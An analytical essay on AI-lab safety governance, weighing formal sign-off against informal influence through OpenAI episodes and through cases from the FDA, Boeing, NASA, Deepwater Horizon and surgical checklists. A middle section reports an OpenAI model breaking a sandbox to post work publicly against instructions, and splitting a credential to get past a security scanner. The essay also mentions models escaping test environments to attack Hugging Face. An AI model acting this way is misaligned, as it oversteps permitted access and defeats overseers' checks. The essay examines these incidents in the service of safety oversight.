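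Even so, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India through its search engine, Bing, before the board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described the test in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this model had posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed to get people used to following the process before the models became more powerful.

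The test had probably begun by late 2022. Fortune (2023) found a post of 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India complained that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, and the post does not show which model was behind the chatbot. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests and confirmed it only years later.

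Accounts differ on who was responsible. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, a summary of an investigation by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, wrote that Altman had allowed it. If Microsoft acted alone, a veto inside OpenAI would have achieved little, because a partner that already has the model can launch it without asking. If Altman allowed the test, the problem was that the chief executive acted as though he could waive a joint rule himself.

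OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when an employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to the account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

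The Indian test is good evidence for the displacement view, since the launch side skipped a compulsory review and apparently suffered no penalty. But the rule still had some effect, because it allowed the employee to report the test as a breach. Without the rule, the employee could have reported only a launch that seemed hasty.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which also draws on Hagey's work. Directors could therefore have relied on two approvals that did not exist, though this does not show that OpenAI released those two additions without approval. A director can easily guard against this by insisting on seeing the signed record.

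Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded by citing the independent review that followed Altman's brief removal in 2023, which concluded that the directors had not removed him over concerns about product safety. Even if that is right, they could have removed him for other reasons and still have received inaccurate information about safety.

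### Murati's check with the general counsel

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave the clearest account of an attempt to exempt a model, in recorded testimony that the court watched on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

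Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She testified that she made sure the model went through the board to be safe.

Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. It also refers to a "decision not to go through the safety board", which suggests that the model was not reviewed. Murati's sworn account is better evidence than a blogger's summary of a newspaper article, so the review probably took place.

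Altman defended his honesty in general terms when he testified the following week. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," according to DW. Neither answer was about the exemption. A representative of OpenAI has called the episode "not a big deal". It could have been a misunderstanding, since a chief executive may mistakenly believe that a lawyer has agreed to something.

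Murati's account also calls for caution. She now runs a competitor, and Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, thought her evidence mostly confused her own story of Altman's removal. But her check with Kwon is the strongest part of her testimony, because whether he had exempted the model is a question of fact that doesn't depend on what she thought of Altman's motives.

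If her account is right, the launch side disputed whether the model needed review at all, as the displacement view predicts, and failed. The rule held, as people who favour binding powers would expect, but this depended on Murati choosing to verify what the chief executive said about his own legal department, which no procedure told her to do. She was also senior enough to get a clear answer from the general counsel and then to send the model for review against Altman's stated understanding. A more junior product manager might have taken his word for it.

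This fits the view that formal and informal authority strengthen each other better than it fits either rival view. The rule gave Murati a question with a definite answer, and her standing let her ask it. But her standing came partly from her official powers as chief technology officer, so the episode can't show how much of her success was due to her personal influence. The reports of her testimony also don't include the safety board's conclusion, so the review may have changed nothing about the release.

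A lab could depend less on having someone like Murati if it required every exemption to be in writing, signed by the responsible lawyer, and sent directly to the reviewers. Altman's remark would then have had no effect until Kwon put it in writing, no matter who heard it. This kind of dispute over classification looks fairly easy to fix, although on the displacement view such disputes are a permanent weakness of formal review.

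### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. TechCrunch counts the Indian test among the warning signs that led to the decision, but Mowshowitz argues that the directors acted over ordinary misconduct by a chief executive and that Altman's allies invented the story of a revolt by safety advocates.

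More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Five days after his dismissal, he was back in his post with a reconstituted board, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The directors had made Murati interim chief executive, but replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, because she quickly began working for Altman's return. She said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted.

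Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the directors who removed Altman. He began to waver when it looked like the company might collapse, and he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a digest of an article in The Atlantic. McCauley testified that the board reversed course once staff began to side with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the old arrangement. The directors who opposed Altman stepped down.

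A formal power that is hard to revoke may still be too damaging to use. In the economic argument for binding powers, a chief executive respects a veto as long as he would lose more than he gained by breaking it. The board never lost its legal right to dismiss Altman, but in November 2023 the staff could make that right damaging to use by leaving. If nine in ten employees had left, the nonprofit would have kept control of a company with hardly anyone in it.

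This is a serious problem for people who think a legal power protects safety staff, because few powers in a company are stronger than the board's right to dismiss its chief executive. Mowshowitz concluded that Altman now effectively controlled OpenAI, and that Altman's earlier assurance that the board could fire him meant very little in practice.

Still, the crisis was an extreme case. The directors had removed a popular leader and barely explained why. Employees were also about to get a chance to sell shares, and according to the digest, some feared losing millions of dollars. A safety committee that delays a launch by three weeks and publishes a worrying test result threatens employees much less and gives them a much fuller explanation. It is hard to imagine 700 people resigning over that. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's present safety committee, told Fortune (2025) that it could request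 delays until the company had taken certain precautions. Directors can use that power without risking the whole company.

The network that restored Altman was not a safety network, but safety advocates could use the same method. If several hundred employees threatened to leave over a dangerous release, they could probably stop it without any formal power. A small group doesn't have this influence. OpenAI carried on after firing three safety researchers in October 2026, although they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

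### Models in use before public release

If a lab requires sign-off only for public release, its staff can use a model internally for months without having to get round the review. During that time, they may give it access to the company's code, computers and passwords.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what can happen in that period. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long stretches, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave some staff monitored access, then paused it after the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not detected.

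In one case, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox, a set of restrictions meant to keep the model from reaching outside systems, blocked the submission. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the submission publicly.

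OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited the model's idea. The consequences were harmless and even useful, but an unreleased model had put its work in front of the public and influenced what other people built. A rule about public release depends on a clearer separation between internal and external use than existed here.

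In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole credential was never scanned. It openly stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

After pausing access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows entire sessions and can halt them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

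If the monitor halts a session, it alerts the employee using the model, who can let the work continue if the alarm seems false. This is probably sensible, because an experienced user can often tell a false alarm from a real one. But someone who wants the task finished is then making a small safety decision alone, and many such decisions could add up to more exposure than one formal launch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model in internal use has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident each week, and staff use it for ten weeks before the public-release review. The chance of at least one incident over the ten weeks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Even a perfect review at the end would not reduce that risk. An earlier review would help, but OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed the behaviour in question. A reviewer at that stage might well have approved the same model, so the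 power to pause mattered more in this case than the power to approve.

OpenAI's account does not identify who approved the first internal use, who ordered the pause or who restored access. A formal body may have done all three, since the company's April 2025 framework covers major new agents even when only staff use them. Or a few trusted researchers may have warned executives, who listened. The episode supports the displacement view by showing that important decisions come before public release, but it does not show that anyone used internal deployment to escape a review. OpenAI also chose which incidents to describe, and its article presents its gradual approach as a success.

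### Aducanumab

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the kind of power that many safety advocates want. A company can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, and it can't dismiss the officials who make the decision or change their rules. The FDA's approval of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, is a useful test of how much such power guarantees.

Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. It later argued that fuller data from one trial showed a benefit at a high dose, though the other trial did not. In November 2020, the FDA asked an advisory committee of outside experts whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voting members said no and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three members of the committee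 resigned.

In December 2022, the staff of two US House committees published the results of their investigation, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (Aduhelm is the drug's brand name). They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and criticised the agency for failing to keep proper records of many of its contacts. The FDA and Biogen also worked together on a briefing document for the advisory committee, so the document gave its outside experts the regulator's and the applicant's joint presentation of the evidence.

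The FDA also changed the standard that aducanumab had to meet. For nine months it had considered the drug for ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. After its advisers and some of its own experts objected, it switched to accelerated approval, which can rest on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency accepted this as such an effect. It had not asked the outside committee about accelerated approval. If reviewers at an AI lab rejected a general release, the launch team could similarly propose a "research preview" that had to meet a lower standard.

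Nobody got round the FDA, so the case supports only part of the displacement view. The decision took shape in informal contact before the application, much as European lawmakers settle bills before the official reading, and then under a standard on which the advisers had not voted. The case also shows a limit to the argument for binding powers, because someone with a veto may not want to use it.

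The investigation can't establish that Biogen's access caused the approval. FDA officials may have sincerely believed that the drug would help people with few alternatives, and they are supposed to talk to companies about difficult applications. The agency's own review found the contacts appropriate.

### Boeing's delegated certification

US law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of this work on its behalf. These authorised representatives answer to the FAA when they approve part of a design, but Boeing pays them. An AI lab would have a similar arrangement if a government gave legal force to sign-off by the lab's own safety officer.

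Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House transportation committee's staff, examines how the aircraft passed certification.

The launch side at Boeing settled a dispute over the classification of MCAS early. In 2013, employees noted that emphasising it as a new function might lead to more certification work and more pilot training, and they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative, who was supposed to protect the regulator's interests, agreed to this and so helped to keep the regulator's attention away from the part that later failed.

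The investigators also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures support the prediction that people who want a launch will influence the signatory if they can't remove the sign-off requirement. They also support the argument that a signatory's authority depends on the company if the company can end their career, even when the state grants that authority.

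The survey doesn't show that pressure caused any particular approval, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply. Full-time government inspectors might still have missed the flaw. The FAA kept the final decision on the aircraft throughout and certified it in 2017 without fully understanding MCAS, and its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. Inspectors outside the company would have been harder to pressure, but they would still have needed someone inside it to tell them what to look at.

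Congress kept the system of delegation, under which Boeing still pays the salaries of the people in these posts, but tried to protect them. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say in whom a manufacturer appoints and made it unlawful for the manufacturer's supervisors to harass or coerce the people appointed.

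## Do staff still speak up, and get heard, once an office owns safety?

A safety signatory can read every test report and still not know that the testers used last month's version of the model unless somebody tells her. Critics of formal control worry that people will stop mentioning such things once an office owns safety, because engineers may assume that the office already knows or fear that a stray remark will stop their launch. In the illustration based on Aghion and Tirole's model, a large enough loss of information cancels all that safety staff gain from a formal right to decide.

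Supporters of formal review expect it to produce more warnings, because a worried employee has somebody to tell and that person has to answer. But in the same lab, a shy tester may report more under a formal rule while a senior engineer who used to phone the chief executive reports less. Warnings also have to reach somebody who will act on them, and at OpenAI some have not, even when staff spoke freely.

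### Warnings that arrived and changed nothing

The testers who thought that GPT-4o "felt" off in April 2025 did tell their colleagues. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of why their warning had so little effect. Before each launch, experienced model designers spend time talking to the new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests miss. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

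A tester's unease therefore fitted none of the categories that could stop the update. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early public use had clearly shown that the model was misbehaving, a problem the testers had only partly been able to describe. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The rule OpenAI adopted afterwards lets qualitative signals block a launch even when the user data looks good. It is meant to make informal warnings count, which suggests that formal and informal authority need not compete. But now that vague unease can hold up a launch, testers may wait until they are surer before mentioning it, even though the vague unease was the useful signal. OpenAI's account omits how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had felt that way about a third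 of updates, ignoring them in April would have been more reasonable than it seems in hindsight.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report on a more serious warning. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

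These employees were not silent, and they had gone to the people with the power to act. Their problem was that those people were also responsible for the schedule. A safety office with the power to halt tests could have treated the same emails differently, but only if the employees had written to it or the executives had passed the emails on. (The Times saw the messages, so it is fairly safe that the exchange took place. Executives probably also receive warnings that come to nothing, and newspapers don't report those.)

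### Working by persuasion

Technology companies already employ people whose job is to raise concerns but who have no power to enforce them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, who ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because product managers controlled the time and money, and leadership judged those managers on launches and on figures such as revenue and monthly users.

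The interviewees became skilled at persuasion. One, whom the researchers call Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another, Dave, found out who had the most influence on each team and made sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. These methods sometimes worked, but the same problem could get fixed on one team and ignored on the next, depending on who worked there. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships the methods relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

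Raising a concern also carried a personal risk. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches and saw that nothing protected him. If the company had required sign-off, an office would have delivered the bad news instead of him, and he might have stayed.

That is roughly what the interviewees wanted. They thought their work would go better if leaders required early reviews and gave ethics staff the authority to insist on changes before a launch. They rely on informal influence and would presumably know if it worked better, so their preference is some evidence for formal authority. But Ali and colleagues did not follow any company through such a change, and two of their observations support the critics of formal control. Some product staff treated ethics as somebody else's problem and tried to hand all of it to the specialists.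 And a director called Siva bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the fairness team. He justified not doing so by saying that each team had its own standards and that launches were already reviewed.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The people with the most to fear from speaking were probably the least likely to take part, so the study may understate the risks.

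### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

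A week later the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues said that former colleagues were afraid to do things that had been normal until the week before, such as disagreeing openly and drawing on outside safety experts. They denied leaking to the press and said they had never knowingly gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

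They say they were given different reasons. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. She had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

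OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the letter. OpenAI said in its public statement, quoted by ABC News, that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not disclosed what the three shared or with whom.

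Outsiders can't settle this, and it may stay unsettled. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the researchers had done. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, relayed a report that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. If that is right, the messages that might have cleared them, or confirmed the company's case, may no longer exist. Informal conversation is useful partly because nobody keeps a record of it, but this also leaves people with little evidence to defend themselves when an employer accuses them.

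In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other advocates pointed out that OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators and then, within days, fired people who worked with them. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but it doesn't show why the company fired them. A company about to admit outside auditors has good reason to care about who tells them what, and also an opportunity to intimidate staff who would talk to them.

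The episode does not prove that formal safety review silences people, because OpenAI had not just introduced a compulsory sign-off. The rules in dispute concern confidential information, and the summer's attacks, press leaks and political scrutiny would have made any company more guarded. The researchers also complained of too little formality. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. By their account, people are afraid because they cannot tell what is allowed, and they asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

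Fear of this kind can spread even if OpenAI is right about all three. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell whether she is doing it too, so she may avoid outside researchers altogether. This can happen even if OpenAI has good legal reasons to keep the details private. The evidence that colleagues fell silent is thin, since it comes from three people who no longer work there and have an interest in the answer. Frightened colleagues would be unlikely to confirm it in public, but outside assessors could learn more by interviewing employees in confidence.

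A drop in candour would do the most damage when few people know about a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten engineers have noticed a flaw and each independently has a 20% chance of telling the person who signs off on the release. The chance that she hears about it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear halves each engineer's chance of speaking up, she still hears about it in about 65% of cases. If only one engineer knows, the same fear cuts the chance from 20% to 10%. She would still hear about most widely known problems, so the lab might conclude that nothing had changed.

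### What staff concern has and has not altered

By late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were talking to a journalist, Mills, who found staff debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at several companies thought their executives were out of touch with the dangers. The October dismissals had clearly not silenced everyone. But employees who describe a danger anonymously to a reporter may have given up on telling the person who signs off on releases, or may have told that person without effect.

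Some people also spoke under their own names. As of July, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, had signed an open letter calling for slower development. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Signing a letter with a thousand others is probably much easier than telling one's own manager that a launch planned for the next week should not happen.

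OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Neither company credited its worried staff for these changes, and the attack on Hugging Face would have been reason enough to make them. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Two employees had raised the monitoring of those tests by email months before the attack, but the executives had kept to the schedule.

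The largest demands remain unmet, as the companies still train new models and the staff who want them to stop have no official way to make that happen. A release sign-off wouldn't give them one, because they object to training, which starts long before there is a model to release. Anthropic made a related point when it told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### The hidden costs of control

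In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested in the laboratory whether control itself makes people less generous. They paired participants as a "principal" and an "agent". The agent had 120 points and could pass any number of them to the principal, who received two points for each one passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or set a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group. A purely selfish agent would pass nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set it.

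Most agents passed fewer points when the principal controlled them by imposing a minimum. When the principal could impose a minimum of 10, agents passed an average of 23.0 points if left free and 17.5 if controlled. The principal received double what they passed, so trusting them yielded 46 points and controlling them yielded 35. With a minimum of 5, agents passed an average of 25.1 points if left free and 12.2 if controlled. Control stopped reducing the principal's earnings only when the minimum was 20, because that guaranteed the principal enough points to offset the loss.

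The averages combine two reactions to the minimum, which forced selfish agents to pass more but led many generous ones to cut back. In a lab, the minimum corresponds to the test report that a rule requires, and the generosity to an engineer's remark that the report leaves something out. A signatory can enforce the report but not the remark, because she doesn't know that there is anything to tell. So she should worry more about generous agents cutting back than the averages suggest, since one generous engineer may be her only source.

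The experiment also suggests how to reduce the problem. In another version, Falk and Kosfeld set the minimum of 10 themselves, and agents passed considerably more than when the principal had imposed it. Agents seem to have resented the distrust more than the limit. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found lower hidden costs when the control was not aimed at one particular agent, or when it protected what the principal already owned. On this evidence, engineers will probably mind a sign-off much less if the board or the law requires it for every launch than if an executive imposes it on a single team after an argument.

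The effect is real but may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants. Control again made many people less generous, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. All of these participants were strangers dividing small sums. Colleagues who have worked together for years may resent such a rule less than strangers would, or may take it more personally.

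### The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how an official structure can keep a warning from being heard, even when no one forbids staff to raise it. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam insulation struck the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't see the damage, and several wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

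In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three separate requests for images, none of which succeeded. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the debris, sent his request through his engineering department rather than through the managers running the mission. Those managers thought the images were something engineers would like to have, not something the flight needed. The chair of the mission management team asked colleagues, but not the engineers assessing the debris, whether anyone had an official requirement for images. She found nobody who did and had the approach to the Defense Department called off.

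Rocha then wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and reminding readers of the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later explained he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

NASA already had an official safety organisation, and its representatives attended the relevant meetings. The board found that they accepted the analysis without independently questioning it, so the safety office didn't help an engineer who had a good question. The board also noted that managers had reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the pictures they needed to prove it. An adviser at an AI lab would be in the same position if she needed the results of an extra week of testing to justify asking for that week.

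The board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and all exceptions to them, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. To set this up, NASA first gave named experts personal warrants to decide technical questions. In 2006 it moved the authority to the engineering organisations at its centres, separate from programme managers. An engineer in Rocha's position would now have an official way to raise concerns without going through the people trying to finish the mission.

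NASA's new arrangement had a public test at a review before Discovery's flight in July 2006. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded "no-go" because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely. The two officials had accepted that the launch could proceed, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Their objections were still on record, and Griffin had to explain his decision to reporters. In 2009, NASA kept Discovery on the ground for about a month because engineers had doubts about a fuel valve.

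These cases suggest that dissent became easier to voice and harder to overlook, while the authority to make the final decision did not move. They can't show that the technical authority caused the change, because seven people had died, the whole agency had changed its habits, and any engineer worried about foam in 2006 would have been heard even without it.

Another reform, which may have mattered as much, had crews on later flights routinely inspect the heat shield in orbit, so nobody had to ask for pictures. A lab could likewise automatically send its signatory the information she needs most, including the raw test results and every tester's comments. Engineers then wouldn't have to decide whether a doubt is worth the trouble of raising.

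### The right to stop work

Many industrial companies go further than giving workers a right to object and tell every worker to stop a job that looks unsafe. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, had such a policy. In March 2010, the month before an explosion on the rig killed 11 people, the inspection company Lloyd's Register surveyed and interviewed workers there as part of a study of Transocean's safety culture.

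Ian Urbina's *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (The New York Times, 2010) reports that only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report actions that might lead to a risky situation without fear of reprisal. They blamed this fear more on decisions at the company's Houston offices than on the leaders aboard. Almost everyone thought they could raise a concern and see it dealt with if the solution was within the rig's control.

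That last condition is close to the position of safety staff at an AI lab. A tester can probably get a colleague to repeat an evaluation the same day, but to get a launch postponed she has to persuade people who are further away, know her less well and have promised the model to customers. She has the same formal right in both cases, but fear makes it much less useful in the second. The survey shows that a right to stop work can exist alongside widespread fear of reporting, though it can't show that any worker on the rig saw the danger in April and kept quiet.

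Deadlines, as well as fear, can discourage staff from stopping work. A 2018 study in *Safety Science* by David Weber and colleagues, on what helps and hinders workers in stopping for safety, is titled *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. A worker who stops a job still has to finish it afterwards, usually by the same deadline. If a lab gives its testers the right to halt a launch but doesn't move the launch date, each halt leaves less time for the remaining tests, so the testers have a reason to use the right sparingly even when nobody would punish them for it.

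## Does compulsory sign-off change what gets released?

Testers who can halt a launch may rarely do so, and a signatory who must approve every launch may rarely refuse. If so, the lab might release the same models on the same days as before. But people who want binding powers think signatories will refuse some launches, and that teams will fix other models in advance because they expect close scrutiny. On the displacement view, the people pushing for launch settle the decision before anyone receives the sign-off form.

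Researchers can't test this disagreement directly because there are too few labs and they are too secretive. Hospitals and banks have used compulsory checks for longer, and researchers can count outcomes there, such as deaths and bad loans.

### The surgical checklist

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania, began using a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team stops before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At each stop, team members confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether somebody has given antibiotics.

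Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, compared 3,733 patients from before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 from after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. If patients' outcomes are independent, these rates imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points for the fall in deaths and 2.7 to 5.3 points for the fall in complications.

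Ontario then made the checklist close to compulsory by requiring hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period.

| Ontario, adjusted risk | Before (95% interval) | After (95% interval) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
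|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.71% (0.66–0.76) | 0.65% (0.60–0.70) | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Complications | 3.86% (3.76–3.96) | 3.82% (3.71–3.92) | 0.97 (0.90–1.03) |

Both intervals include an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no change. The same kind of checklist seemed to halve deaths in eight hospitals but to have little or no effect across a province.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, thought the likely reason was that Ontario's teams hadn't really used the checklist. He argued in *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the study, that a checklist takes time, training and local support to work. The very high compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves, and a nurse can tick a box for a conversation that never happened. Of the possible explanations, this one should most worry anyone designing a safety sign-off, because a lab could also record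 a signature for every launch without reviewing any of them thoroughly.

Evidence from England gives some support to Leape's explanation. Mayer and colleagues (2016) found that teams completed all three parts of the checklist in only 62% of operations. Patients in those operations had lower odds of complications than patients whose teams completed less of it (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.37 to 0.87), but there was no clear difference in deaths. However, the teams that completed the checklist may just have been more careful or had easier operations.

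Weak statistical power only partly explains the Ontario result. The study can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, since a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, if real, would mean about 64 fewer deaths in the later three months. But it more or less rules out an effect as large as the one in the first study. Its confidence interval for deaths extends only to a 20% reduction in the odds, while Haynes and colleagues had seen a fall of nearly half.

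The hospitals also differed. Ontario's patients were already about half as likely to die as those in the first study, and its hospitals probably took many of the listed precautions before the checklist was required. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could have been due to chance. The first study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison hospitals and the staff knew that researchers were watching them.

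Later research suggests that the checklist can work in rich countries. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, was not statistically significant. Haynes and colleagues (2017) followed 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme. Over three years, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in those hospitals and rose slightly in the rest of the state's hospitals. The volunteers were presumably keener to begin with, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of their keenness.

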